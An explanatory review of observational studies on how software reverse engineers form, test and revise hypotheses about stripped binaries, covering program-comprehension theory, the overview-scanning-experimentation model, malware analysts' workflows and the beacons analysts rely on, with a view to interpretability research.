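# How software reverse engineers form and revise hypotheses: what observational studies show, and what they imply for interpretability research

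## What does a reverse engineer have to work out, and how can the reasoning be observed?

Software reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts study malware to learn what it does to a computer, look for security flaws in products whose source code isn't public, and recover the design of old, undocumented software. Few researchers have studied how analysts work. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues logged 72 people as they worked for *RE-Mind*, and counted only four earlier studies of human behaviour in reverse engineering. The oldest dates from 2006, and one of the four teams built a recording system but ran no experiment on it.

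Research on how programmers understand source code is older and larger than research on reverse engineers, and most of the ideas in the newer studies come from it. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained neural network computes, have a broadly similar problem to reverse engineers, because both start with a working system and no account of its parts.

### What compilation discards

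Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The resulting file is a binary. Here is a short C function that rejects PINs of fewer than four characters:

```c
/* Reject PINs that are too short */
int check_pin(const char *pin) {
    int len = strlen(pin);
    if (len < 4) {
        puts("PIN too short");
        return 0;
    }
    return 1;
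}
```

Vendors often strip a binary before they ship it, which means that they remove the names of its functions and variables. A disassembler, a tool that shows a binary as readable machine instructions, would display the stripped function roughly like this:

```
sub_401150:
    sub   rsp, 8
    call  strlen
    cmp   eax, 3
    jle   loc_401168
    mov   eax, 1
loc_401163:
    add   rsp, 8
    ret
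loc_401168:
    lea   rdi, "PIN too short"
    call  puts
    mov   eax, 0
    jmp   loc_401163
```

The comment, the types and the names `check_pin`, `pin` and `len` are gone. `sub_401150` is only the function's address with a prefix that the disassembler adds. An analyst has to infer the types. On Linux machines with this kind of processor, a function's first argument arrives in `rdi`, a register (a small storage slot in the processor). This function passes `rdi` untouched to `strlen`, which measures the length of a text, so the argument must be a text. The 4 in the source has become a 3 because the compiler turned "less than 4" into "less than or equal to 3", and nobody can tell from the binary which one the programmer typed.

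The error message survives, along with the two library calls, the constant and the branch. The names `strlen` and `puts` survive because the program uses them to look up the functions when it runs, but a vendor who copies the library into the binary can strip them too. The word "PIN" remains only because the programmer chose to print it. If the function had returned 0 without printing anything, an analyst could still work out that it rejects texts shorter than four characters, but would have to look elsewhere in the program for the reason.

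A reverse engineer has to work out what the code does and what it is for, but only the first can be fully worked out from the instructions. Tennor (2015), in *Reverse Engineering Cognition*, a literature review for the American research organisation MITRE, reproduces seven questions that Erdos and Sneed thought a maintenance programmer must answer about a half-understood program. They include where a procedure is called from, what its arguments and results are, and where a variable changes, but none is about purpose. Tennor also cites a more demanding standard from Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, for whom a person understands a program when they can explain it, and its relation to its field of use, in terms quite different from the symbols in the code. By that standard, understanding the example means being able to say that it rejects short PINs, not only that it compares a length with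 3.

### The parts of a binary and the tools for reading them

A function is a named or numbered piece of a program that other pieces can call. Within a function, the smallest unit most studies measure is the basic block, a run of instructions with one entry and one exit. The example has four basic blocks. The first ends at the conditional jump `jle`, the second sets the result to 1, the third returns, and the fourth prints the message. A control-flow graph is a drawing of a function's basic blocks with arrows for the possible jumps between them. In the example, the first block leads to the second or the fourth, and both lead to the third. A call graph is a drawing of a program's functions with arrows for the calls between them.

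Even small programs produce many basic blocks. The two exercises that Mantovani and colleagues set came from 353 lines of C and together contained 155.

Analysts move around a binary using cross-references, which link a function, string or address to every place in the program that uses it. An analyst who finds "PIN too short" in a list of strings can follow its cross-reference to `sub_401150`, and from there to whatever calls that function. Disassemblers such as IDA Pro, Ghidra and Binary Ninja combine these views and let the analyst rename things and add comments. They also include a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code. In the example, a decompiler might produce an `if` statement that checks `strlen(a1)`, where `a1` is a placeholder for the lost variable name.

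Static analysis means examining a program without running it, and dynamic analysis means examining it while it runs. In dynamic analysis, an analyst might type "123" into the program under a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and display its memory, and watch which branch it takes. A run shows only the path that the chosen input triggers, whereas reading the code covers every path but requires the analyst to work out mentally what each instruction does to the machine. Both methods require a good deal of background knowledge. Tennor's list includes the hardware, the operating system and how compilers typically generate code, and much of the hardware knowledge has to be learned again for each new processor family.

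### Understanding as guessing and checking

Brooks (1983), in *Towards a theory of the comprehension of computer programs*, proposed that people understand a program by forming hypotheses about it and checking them. In the account of this theory in Tiemens (1989), *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, a programmer starts with a primary hypothesis, a broad description of what the whole program does, such as "this program produces invoices". The programmer forms it as soon as they have any information about the program's purpose, and the program's name is usually enough. They then derive subsidiary hypotheses from it, following one branch downwards until a hypothesis is specific enough to check against visible details in the code.

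Brooks uses the word "beacon" for a detail in the code that supports a programmer's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the code sorts something, a typical beacon is a pair of loops around a few lines that compare two values and swap them. Once satisfied that the hypothesis is right, the programmer "binds" it to those lines, treating them as explained, and returns to an earlier hypothesis that still needs checking. Comprehension is complete when all the hypotheses are bound to code and no lines are left unexplained.

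Some beacons are stronger evidence than others. A swap of two values, for example, may belong to a sort or to an undo command. A programmer scanning for one beacon will also notice unusually strong ones unrelated to the current hypothesis, and these bias the programmer's later guesses. Readers also differ in whether they use beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, concluded that novices do not seem to use them.

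*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995), a survey of six models of how programmers understand code, describes three ways a hypothesis can fail. The programmer cannot find code that would verify it, finds that one piece of code fits several hypotheses, or is left with code that no hypothesis explains. The programmer can then form a new hypothesis or reinterpret the same lines. On Tiemens's account, people mostly reinterpret, because they can rarely think of many alternatives that would produce the same behaviour. If a program prints its numbers in ascending order, a programmer will go on believing that it sorts them even after failing to find the sort. This is reasonable, since the ordered output is itself evidence of sorting, but with a weaker starting clue the same habit would lead programmers to hold on to wrong guesses.

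Von Mayrhauser and Vans classify Brooks's work as based on observation of himself. Stanley Letovsky had professional programmers speak while they tried to understand a program, and in *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) he sorted what they said into types of event, including questions and conjectures. According to the survey by von Mayrhauser and Vans, he distinguished three kinds of conjecture. A "what" conjecture classifies something, a "how" conjecture proposes the method by which the code reaches a goal, and a "why" conjecture proposes a purpose. For the example function, these might be "this value is a length", "it enforces a minimum by comparing with 3" and "the program refuses short PINs". Each can range from a loose guess to a near certainty.

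Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warned in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* that readers can misunderstand a program when they rely only on local clues. A programmer may carry out one intention in several distant parts of a program, so someone who reads only one part can reach a reasonable but false conclusion. A reader who sees only `sub_401150`, for instance, would not know whether its caller ignores the result.

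Von Mayrhauser and Vans accept that hypotheses guide comprehension but reject Brooks's claim that nothing else does. People also read code systematically, line by line, and build up an understanding from the details, especially when the code is unfamiliar. In their own integrated model, the programmer switches between the two directions. A programmer who recognises a beacon searches top-down for confirming clues, and one who reaches unrecognisable code goes back to reading. The experiments behind most of these models used programs of under 900 lines, and the survey found only one experiment on these elements of comprehension that used more than 40,000 lines. Vans (1996), in a dissertation that von Mayrhauser supervised, later observed 11 maintenance engineers doing real tasks on large systems.

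### Where a good first guess comes from

The theories above describe what happens to a hypothesis once somebody has it, while research on decisions under pressure offers an explanation for why an expert's first idea tends to be usable. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the recognition-primed decision model in 1985 to explain how experienced fire commanders choose a course of action without listing options, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website. The original report, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, found that in over 80% of cases the commanders identified the situation as typical of a kind they knew and took the action that went with that kind. In fewer than 12% of cases did the researchers find any evidence that a commander had compared two or more options side by side.

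An expert's first option comes from recognizing the situation, and a quick test often follows. In ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the expert imagines how the action would play out and proceeds if the outcome is acceptable. Otherwise, the expert modifies the action, reassesses the situation or moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) brought Klein's theory into this field in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, the interview study that produced a three-phase model of the analyst's work. They reasoned that an analyst recognises parts of a program much as a commander recognises a kind of fire. Someone who notices a call for a secure random number next to several bit shifts may immediately take the function for cryptography and choose the next step accordingly. They had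 earlier found that people who hunt for vulnerabilities rely heavily on experience, and they proposed Klein's model as one these experts may be using. The comparison calls for caution, because a fire leaves no time to compare options, whereas their participants had spent between several hours and several weeks on the programs they discussed and so had time to weigh alternatives.

Klein uses "mental simulation" to mean imagining the result of an action, while researchers who study programmers use it to mean stepping through code in one's head as if one were the machine.

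### Why results on source code may not hold for binaries

Votipka and colleagues doubted that the findings on programmers would fully apply to reverse engineers. A programmer who maintains a system can usually consult its documentation or ask a colleague who wrote part of it. Reverse engineers typically have no source code, no internal documents and no access to the people who wrote the software. They also often want to find and exploit a flaw, whereas a maintainer wants to fix a known fault or add a feature.

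Some developers also deliberately make their programs hard to analyse. Some pack the program, compressing or encrypting its code so that it becomes readable only when it runs. Others obfuscate the code, rewriting it to do the same thing in a more confusing way, or add checks that detect a debugger and change the program's behaviour.

These differences remove some of what programmers rely on in Brooks's theory. The program's name may be missing or false, so the analyst has to find another source for the primary hypothesis. Stripping destroys beacons such as the function name `Sort`. A loop with a swap inside survives, but as memory loads, stores and jumps that the analyst must first reassemble into a loop. Experienced programmers also rely on conventions that von Mayrhauser and Vans list as rules of discourse, for example that a program contains no dead code and that a condition the code tests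 can sometimes be true. An obfuscator can break both rules on purpose by inserting instructions that do nothing and tests that always come out the same way. Such code will mislead analysts more the more faithfully they follow the conventions.

Tennor was more optimistic. In both settings the goal is to recover a person's ideas, and it helps to know the field the software serves. For example, someone who understands how ticketing works will take apart ticketing software faster. Tennor therefore recommended checking whether the known differences between novice and expert programmers also hold for analysts of binaries, which would take less work than repeating all the research.

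### Ways of observing an analyst's reasoning

A hypothesis is a private event, and researchers have to choose which traces of it to collect.

| Method | What researchers can see | What they miss | How it may disturb the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision interview | The reasons an expert gives for choices in a real case | Steps the expert has forgotten, and dead ends that hindsight tidies away | Not at all during the original work; questions may prompt reasons made up afterwards |
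| Think-aloud | Guesses and questions in the order they come | Whatever is too quick or too habitual to put into words | Speaking takes attention and may change how people read |
| Task analysis | The goals, steps and decision points of the job | Differences between people, and changes of mind | Very little |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, for how long, in what order | What the person concludes | Laboratory conditions, stillness, short sessions |
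| Restricted focus viewer | Which block a person uncovers, and for how long | Quick glances across the screen | Slows every move |
| Action logging | Each click, jump, rename and comment, with its time | Reasons, and notes on paper | Very little, unless the tool is unfamiliar |

The critical decision method is an interview in which an expert goes through a real past case while the interviewer probes each decision. Votipka and colleagues modified it by having their 16 participants reopen their tools and repeat the original steps, because experts do much of their work automatically and would leave it out of a spoken account. All but one participant shared their screen. The interviewer, who had six years of professional experience in reverse engineering, asked about decisions, hypotheses and questions, methods of reading or running the code, and beacons. For each hypothesis, he asked why the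 participant had thought it might be true and how they had tested it.

The team considered two alternatives to re-enactment. A program new to the participant would have been closer to ordinary work but could have taken weeks. A toy program would have been quick, but the process would have been shallower and the range of software narrower. In a re-enactment, however, the participant already knows the answer. The interviewer encouraged people to include steps that had led nowhere, and the team believed the effect of the re-enactment was small, though they had no session on an unknown program to compare it with. They also state that a study of this kind cannot establish how common or how effective any practice is.

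In a think-aloud study, participants voice their thoughts during the task, or just after it in the retrospective version. No other method in the table records a guess in words as it forms. However, talking aloud may distort the process being studied. In *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) obtained different results from programmers who talked aloud than from those who did not.

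Task analysis breaks a job into its goals and steps, usually from interviews, manuals and observation. Tennor reproduces a procedure in roughly this form. Its eight steps run from gathering strings and library calls, through picking a function of interest and identifying its algorithms, to renaming, commenting and returning to step 2. The procedure is useful to a beginner, but it leaves out most of what a researcher studying hypotheses wants to know, such as how the analyst picked the function and what happened when the algorithm turned out to be a different one.

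Eye tracking uses a camera to record fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers assume that a long fixation indicates attention or effort, but a person can stare at an instruction while thinking about something else. Mantovani and colleagues decided against eye tracking because skilled analysts are rare and live far apart, and because even simple exercises take hours of concentration, which is hard to sustain in a laboratory while keeping one's head still.

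They chose a restricted focus viewer instead, a display that blurs everything except the part the participant selects. In their web-based disassembler, only the basic block under the mouse pointer was readable. This gave them a precise record from participants in different countries, but it slowed people down and prevented the quick glance over a whole graph that an experienced analyst might rely on. They also left out the decompiler and the debugger, so the set-up captures only the reading of machine instructions. RevEngE, a recording system from 2018, logs window changes, mouse clicks and new processes inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which analysts can run ordinary tools.

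Logs of this kind don't record analysts' reasons, except partly through the names analysts assign. Mantovani and colleagues' system stored every new name a participant gave to a function or variable, along with the time and the location in the binary. An analyst who renames `sub_401150` to `check_pin` has written down a hypothesis, though the log doesn't show how sure they were.

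## What do analysts do first, next and last?

The fullest account of the order in which analysts work comes from 16 interviews that Votipka and colleagues held between October 2018 and January 2019 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. Their model has three phases. An analyst gets a broad view of the program (overview), skims the parts that look promising (sub-component scanning), and then runs small tests to settle particular questions (focused experimentation). The analyst repeats the skimming and testing until reaching the goal, such as finding a security flaw or learning what a piece of malware does to a computer.

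### How the team got from interviews to phases

The researchers advertised on Reddit and on forums for disassembler users, wrote to ranked hacking-competition teams and to companies that run bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws), and approached people at conferences. Of the 68 people who completed a screening questionnaire, 42 qualified by having at least three years' experience and rating themselves at least three out of five. The researchers invited them in random order, ten at a time, and stopped after 16 interviews, when further interviews produced no new themes.

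Eleven of the 16 analysts hunted for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Their experience ranged from 3 to 21 years. Three couldn't show their ordinary work because it was confidential, so they used a challenge binary (a practice program) and told the interviewer where their work on a larger program would differ. The others re-enacted a recent real case. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average.

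Two researchers then coded the interviews, which means that they attached labels from a fixed list, the codebook, to passages of the transcript and video. For example, one label marks a hypothesis that rests on prior experience, and another marks one that the analyst reached by fully reading or running the code. The pair built the list together from three interviews and coded the other 13 separately. After every three they compared results, settled their differences and went back over the earlier interviews. They finished once Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, had reached 0.8. The formula is

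α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement between the coders and D_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Coders who always agree score 1 and coders who label at random score about 0, so at 0.8 the pair disagreed a fifth as much as chance would predict.

The evidence is stronger for the labels than for the phases. The codebook has labels for hypotheses, questions, beacons, methods and decisions, but none for phases. The researchers found the phases afterwards by grouping the labels, and they don't report checking whether a second team would have divided the work in the same places. Because the interviewer asked about every hypothesis, hypotheses would feature heavily in the results even if they guided little of the work.

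The counts below show how many participants mentioned or did something during the session. A participant who didn't mention a habit may still have it, so Votipka and colleagues ran no statistical comparisons between participants.

### Overview: deciding where to look

Analysts usually start with some idea of what a program does or contains. Two of the 16 had a short description of the program, two knew its user interface, and seven guessed from experience what such a program was likely to contain. None of them knew how it was organised inside. For example, an analyst can guess that a secure messaging app encrypts messages without knowing which algorithm it uses or where the encryption code is.

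Fifteen of the 16 analysts began by listing the program's strings and its calls to libraries. For example, an analyst who knows that a piece of malware opens a certain file can find the library calls that open files and jump to the code that uses them. Seven looked for a feature they expected to find. One searched a device's firmware (its built-in software) for `httpd`, a common name for a web server.

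Seven analysts ran the program early to see how it behaved in ordinary use. A few looked at material around the code, such as the file's metadata or the images it loads. One analyst checks a binary's security protections first, because he once pursued a long line of investigation that those protections made pointless. Analysts of packed malware have to unpack it first.

One vulnerability hunter with 21 years' experience ran a program first and used what he saw to search its code. When he started it, a pop-up appeared about the free version's limited features. There was nowhere to enter an access code, so he inferred that the program must be using a web service to check whether he had a licence. He then opened the program in a disassembler and searched for the pop-up's text, because he expected the licence check to be near it.

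In Brooks's terms, the analyst had a primary hypothesis (the program checks somewhere whether this copy is licensed) and a subsidiary one (it contacts a server to do so). Before reading any instructions, he also knew to look for the pop-up's text. A cross-reference from that string would lead him to the function that displays the pop-up, and a conditional jump shortly before it would probably be the check. His guess about the server was weaker than his guess about the location, because a program that read a licence file from the disk wouldn't need a box for a code either. Searching for the pop-up's text makes sense in both cases, because some branch has to lead to the pop-up however the program checks the licence.

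After the overview, the analyst has rough hypotheses and an idea of which functions deserve a closer look. Fourteen of the 16 participants relied first on experience to choose among them. One, who looks for flaws in iPhone apps, has a ranked list of library calls that programmers often misuse, and goes through it in order. When nothing looked familiar, participants used simple rules, such as starting with the largest functions or avoiding a function that the program calls from a hundred places, since it is probably an error check that the compiler added. All 16 had some rule of this kind, so the recognition that Klein described in fire commanders explains only part of how analysts begin.

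Programmers who maintain software can usually skip this phase, because a fault report or a requested change already points them to the code. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024), a survey that adapts the three phases, lists two main differences between understanding binaries and understanding source code. Analysts of binaries have a greater need for an overview, and they use a wider variety of beacons.

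Five participants sometimes skip the overview and go straight to `main`, the function where a C program's own code normally begins, when, as one put it, "it's clear where the actual behavior starts that matters." Votipka and colleagues also count all 16 participants as seeking a high-level view at the start, which is consistent only if the five skip the overview for some programs and not for others. That would make sense, because in a small program whose `main` calls a handful of functions, reading from the top takes little time and gives much the same view.

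### Sub-component scanning: skimming for an explanation

Fifteen participants then deliberately skimmed the functions they had picked, looking for beacons such as strings, library calls and constants. One explained that close reading makes it easy to get stuck in the details of one function when there may be something much better to look at elsewhere.

Some participants followed one thing through the code and ignored the rest. Eight traced specific data, for example to see what a function does with its input, and seven traced specific paths through the branches. An analyst who traced the argument of `sub_401150`, the PIN function in the earlier example, would see it go to `strlen` and nowhere else. Without reading the code on either side of the branch, they could conclude that only the length of the text matters to this function.

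In this phase, analysts turn the vague hypotheses from the overview into specific ones. Fifteen participants formed hypotheses by noticing a similarity to something they had seen before. When nothing matched, they had to read the code in depth or run it to work out the behaviour, which takes longer. Often the analyst can label the function after a scan and move on, but sometimes skimming isn't enough. For example, an analyst who sees a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, may suspect that a long input could overwrite neighbouring memory. This is a real flaw only if a user's input can reach the call at full length, which the analyst investigates in the next phase.

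### Focused experimentation, and the way back

Thirteen participants tested hypotheses by running the code under conditions they had set. One suspected that a program needed two input files with a particular first line to reach a risky piece of code, so she ran it with such files in a debugger. Twelve used a debugger at this stage, and eight used tools that record network traffic or changes to files. Seven changed Windows registry settings to alter the program's environment. Five patched the binary, changing its instructions to force it down the path they wanted to see.

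Participants also tested hypotheses by comparing the program's output with that of other code. Eight rewrote part of the program in a high-level language, based on what they thought it did, and five looked for a public version of an algorithm they believed they had recognised.

Nine participants read code line by line, but only when the alternatives would have taken more effort. Sometimes the question concerned just a few simple lines. In other cases, running the program would have taken too much preparation. One analyst, for example, would have had to emulate a cheap camera's software on his own computer. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. Line-by-line reading is thus a much smaller part of the work here than in von Mayrhauser and Vans's account of programmers, who fall back on it whenever source code is unfamiliar.

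The seven participants who ran the program in the overview phase were observing it, while runs in the final phase were mostly tests. *SoK* (2026), an overview of AI-assisted binary analysis, makes this distinction between observing a run and changing the inputs, the program's state or its environment to check a hypothesis.

After a test, the analyst goes back to scanning. Suppose a debugger shows that `sub_401150` returns 0 for the input "123" and 1 for "1234". The analyst now has good reason to believe that the function enforces a minimum length, and can scan its caller to see what the program does when the function returns 0. That scan raises new questions. Analysts can also abandon a test halfway if they notice a beacon they had missed and it answers the question. Bryant's 2012 dissertation on how reverse engineers make sense of assembly code, which included observations of four people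 on a set task, had already described a cycle of guesses and checks. Votipka and colleagues added what analysts do at each point in the cycle.

Recordings of live work also fit the loop. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared logs of human analysts and AI agents working on the same two small challenge programs. Neither group had a debugger, so the logs can't show the move to running code. The people kept returning to functions they had already visited and tended to follow the program's local structure. The strongest agents jumped around the binary, collected code from all over it and rarely went back. Even so, three of the nine agents were statistically no more than one point worse than the best human analysts on a seven-point scale of understanding. People may therefore return to functions more because they can keep only so much code in mind than because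 the problem requires it, at least for programs small enough to fit into an agent's working memory.

### Why analysts move from reading to running

Participants worked mostly with static methods in the first two phases and dynamic ones in the last. Early on, an analyst needs to cover the whole program, which a list of strings does and a single run doesn't. Later, the analyst often needs to know what value a variable holds at a certain point. A debugger can show that in one run, whereas someone reading the code may have to trace the value through every function that touches it. One participant said the flow of a complex program is hard to follow in the code, but a recording of a run shows plainly whether the program reached a given piece of code.

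Fourteen of the 16 analysts switched between static and dynamic views at least once, and Votipka and colleagues report that 14 had to carry information between the two by hand. To learn which length reaches the comparison in `sub_401150`, an analyst finds the instruction in the disassembler, sets the debugger to pause there, runs the program and copies the value into their notes. Many operating systems also load a program at a different address each time, so the addresses in the two tools may not match.

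Four participants made switching between the disassembler and the debugger easier by keeping both open side by side. One of them stepped through `main` in the debugger while following it in the disassembler. He used the disassembler to choose a branch and the debugger to force the program to take it. Another participant kept reading the code because he found the switch daunting and had already set up his environment. So how an analyst tests a hypothesis depends partly on which tool is already open, and an awkward set-up can lead to a weaker test.

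Five participants weighed a similar trade-off when choosing whether to read decompiled code or machine instructions. Decompiled code is much quicker to read, but the decompiler sometimes gets it wrong. One participant spends most of his time in the decompiler because he knows the specific ways in which it fails. If it shows him an infinite loop that no sensible programmer would write, he first suspects a decompiler error.

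### How far to trust the order of the phases

Hindsight probably distorts the order of the phases more than it distorts the study's other findings. An analyst who remembers which function held the flaw will reach it quickly when recounting the search, so days of wandering can look like a steady narrowing from overview to experiment. Some participants also withheld confidential steps, but Votipka and colleagues report that these were details, such as the keywords someone searches for, and that everyone still described their general process.

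Mantovani and colleagues describe the interviews as participants recalling anecdotes. That is a little harsh, since participants repeated their steps with their tools open, but a re-enactment can't show how long each phase took or how often an analyst returned to an earlier one.

The researchers interviewed only experienced analysts because they wanted to design tools around expert habits. Without beginners for comparison, we can't tell whether the three phases distinguish experts from beginners. The eight-step procedure in Tennor's review also begins with strings and library calls, so a beginner who follows written instructions may start the same way as an expert.

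The interviews also don't show that working in this order helps. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) makes a stronger claim about people who reconstruct a chip's design from a list of its components and connections. All the participants went through three phases, different from those in the software study, and the paper suggests that going through them in order is essential to solving the task. But because everyone worked in the same order, the study can't show what happens in a different one.

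### Malware analysts often run the program first

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional malware analysts from 18 companies for about an hour each. Agreement between their two coders reached an alpha of 0.823. They asked participants to explain their usual procedure as if teaching it, whereas Votipka and colleagues had asked for one particular case, so the answers probably lean towards how the work ought to go.

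Before starting an analysis, these analysts decide whether to examine the sample closely. Most of them handle between 5 and 20 samples a week. They compare a new sample's strings, behaviour and hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file) with those of known malware, and give low priority to variants of families they have already seen. A match gives the analyst a hypothesis about the whole program, which they can often accept without reading any code.

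Nineteen of the 21 then followed one of five workflows, in which some steps are optional:

| Goal | Usual order | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Block known malware | Strings for programs, a run for documents | 1 |
| Write signatures that detect malicious behaviour | Strings, a run, then close reading if the run reveals too little | 8 |
| Report on a sample or assign it to a family | Strings, close reading, sometimes a run | 3 |
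| Trace the stages of an attack | A run, then close reading | 3 |
| Follow attackers' methods over time | Strings, a run, close reading, then imitating the malware to collect data from the attackers' servers | 4 |

The process varies with both the goal and the sample. Four participants prefer to run heavily obfuscated malware and let it undo its own obfuscation, while two don't run it if they recognise the technique.

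Like the participants in the earlier study, these analysts mostly begin by looking at the list of strings, a light form of static analysis. Fifteen of the 19 then run the sample before they read its code closely, whereas in the three-phase model most of the running comes after the reading. Yong Wong and colleagues point out that they studied only malware analysts, not reverse engineers in general, but this can't fully explain the difference. Five participants in the earlier study demonstrated their work on malware, and Votipka and colleagues were surprised to find that malware analysts and vulnerability hunters followed the same process, differing only in details such as which library calls they looked for.

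A better explanation may be that the two studies cover different stages of the work. One of the malware analysts said he first runs a sample in a virtual machine and, if it does nothing, tries a physical computer. He turns to what he calls reverse engineering, meaning unpacking and disassembling the sample by hand, only if that fails too. The whole three-phase process could fit inside this last step. The times also fit this explanation. Fifteen of the malware analysts let a sample run for less than five minutes, while participants in the earlier study spent hours or weeks on each program.

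Three analysts instead read the code closely before running it. One of them writes reports for readers who want to know everything a piece of malware can do, such as record keystrokes or take screenshots. A single run might trigger none of these abilities, so it makes sense for this analyst to start with the code.

Running a program first doesn't always reveal what it does. Some malware does nothing if it detects that it is inside a virtual machine, or that the computer's language and time zone don't match those of its intended victims, so a run in which nothing happens is weak evidence that a program is harmless. Sixteen of the participants in Yong Wong and colleagues' study use techniques such as debugging or patching to get past these checks. Others read the code to find out what the malware checks for, set up a computer that matches, and run the sample again.

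## Which clues do analysts rely on to guess what code does?

Analysts can usually guess what a function does without reading all of it, because something in it resembles code they have seen before. Brooks called such details beacons. All 16 analysts interviewed by Votipka and colleagues drew conclusions from single beacons, and 12 also drew them from sequences, such as several library calls in a particular order.

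The interviewer asked why each beacon had stood out and how the participant knew that it meant one thing and not another. Some beacons are much more ambiguous than others. One participant, investigating a piece of malware, noticed a call to `GetProcAddress`. A Windows program normally lists the library functions it needs in a table inside the file, which analysts read early on. `GetProcAddress` lets a program look up a library function while it runs, so the function doesn't have to appear in the table. The participant knew the call well from obfuscated code and guessed that the malware was building a second table to hide its more suspicious calls.

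Many harmless programs also use `GetProcAddress`, for example to check whether the computer's version of Windows has a certain feature. His guess was reasonable mainly because he already knew he was looking at malware. A beacon is generally stronger evidence the less often it appears in code that does something else.

### The kinds of clue

Votipka and colleagues counted how many participants used each kind of clue while skimming code. The examples come from their interviews.

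| Clue | Analysts (of 16) | Example, and the guess that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls | 15 | `GetProcAddress`: the program is hiding some of its calls |
| Strings | 15 | Addresses of famous websites: the code is testing the internet connection |
| Shape of the control flow | 13 | A comparison of one value with a list of constants: the code is finding out which product it runs on |
| Constants | 11 | A count from 0 to 51: a deck of cards |
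| Variable names | 11 | `hold`: a hand of poker |
| Compiler habits | 8 | Instructions that save registers at the start of a function: routine, safe to skip |
| Position in the program's flow | 6 | A function that runs after `main`: it cleans up before the program ends |
| Function prototypes (a function's name, arguments and result) | 5 | The types of the arguments: what kind of data each variable holds |

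Analysts often combine several kinds of clue. One vulnerability hunter skipped the first instructions of a function because he recognised them as the compiler's routine for saving values. He then identified the registers that held the function's arguments. He had looked at the public source code of FreeBSD, an operating system, so he knew that the second argument held data from outside the kernel (the core of the operating system). This let him find attacker-controlled data after reading a few instructions.

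Earlier research on source code had already identified library calls, strings, constants, variable names and sequences of operations as clues. Votipka and colleagues regard control-flow shapes, compiler habits and position in the program's flow as new clues, which analysts need because a binary offers few others. Compiler habits are clearly new, since source code has none. Control-flow shapes are less clearly new, because Brooks's own example of a beacon included one, a pair of loops around a swap. The difference may be that programmers see loops written out in source code, while analysts have to recognise them from jumps.

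Eleven analysts relied on variable names. Vendors often strip these out, but not everyone in the study was reading a stripped binary. The list of clues also includes programmers' comments, for cases where the analyst has the source code. One participant used the function name `httpd_ipc_init` in a router's software. He read "ipc" as inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between running programs, and suspected that anything able to send such messages could attack the router. Presumably fewer analysts could use names if the binaries were fully stripped.

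Clues also differ in when they are useful. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* lists strings and library calls as beacons in all three phases of analysis, and parts of the user interface only in the overview phase. The other kinds in the table appear only in the two later phases, when the analyst is looking at particular functions.

### An example: recognising a connectivity check

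One malware analyst showed the interviewer a function from a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls. The function was a script, so he could read it as text without a disassembler. In outline, it does this:

```
for each site in (microsoft.com, google.com, bing.com):
    open a connection to the site
    set some options, such as "no-cache"
    send the request
    t = the date in the site's reply, in seconds
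    if t is greater than 1388534400:
        return t
```

He looked first at the website names and recognised them as sites that any computer on the internet can normally reach. This makes some explanations unlikely. For example, malware designed to send stolen data to its owner would contact a server the owner controls.

Next he concluded from the library calls that open the connection, and the strings around them, that the code was only trying to connect to each site. Finally, he inferred from the constant in the comparison that the function returns a non-zero value if it connects. He had often seen this combination in programs checking whether they were online, so he took this function to be a connectivity check. The variable names, which included `zzo` and `ttw`, would not have helped him.

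His explanation accounts for most of the function, but it doesn't explain the date. Many computers store a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and on this scale 1388534400 is the first moment of 2014. The function therefore returns the website's time only if it is later than the start of 2014. This fits a connectivity check, but the function could also be fetching the correct date from a source the computer's owner can't change, which would be useful to malware that is meant to start or stop on a certain day. The code that calls the function would show whether the malware uses the date or only checks that it got one. Votipka and colleagues don't mention whether the analyst looked there. He hadn't met Brooks's standard, under which a reader has understood a program only when no line is left unexplained, but he knew enough to decide whether this function deserved more of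 his time.

### Following a clue to the code that uses it

Lists of strings and library calls are useful mainly because analysts can follow cross-references from each entry to the code that uses it. This probably explains why the 15 participants who began with such lists made them inside a disassembler, and none used `strings`, a stand-alone command that prints the text in a file. That command gives much the same list without the links. All 16 participants preferred tools that connect their results to particular lines of code.

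An analyst can also start from an expectation and look for a clue that fits, like the participant who searched for `httpd`. Such a search can easily miss its target because the programmer may have used another word. For example, a program may check licences even if a search for "license" finds nothing. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) reports an experiment in which developers varied widely in the names they gave to variables and functions.

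The number of cross-references is useful too. One participant's rule was to avoid any function with a hundred callers, which makes sense because a function used throughout the program reveals little about any one part of it. But malware that keeps its strings encrypted often calls the same decryption function wherever it needs a string, so an analyst following this rule would miss the function that makes the rest of the program readable.

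Cross-references include only the links that the disassembler detects. If malware finds a library function through `GetProcAddress`, the call has no entry in the table of library functions, so no cross-reference leads from the table to the code that makes the call.

The participant who described the fallback rule of starting with the largest function said that it works as long as she can tell the program's own code from library code. A function may also be worth a look because it is next to something interesting. These rules help the analyst decide where to start reading, but not guess what the code there does.

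### Constants as fingerprints

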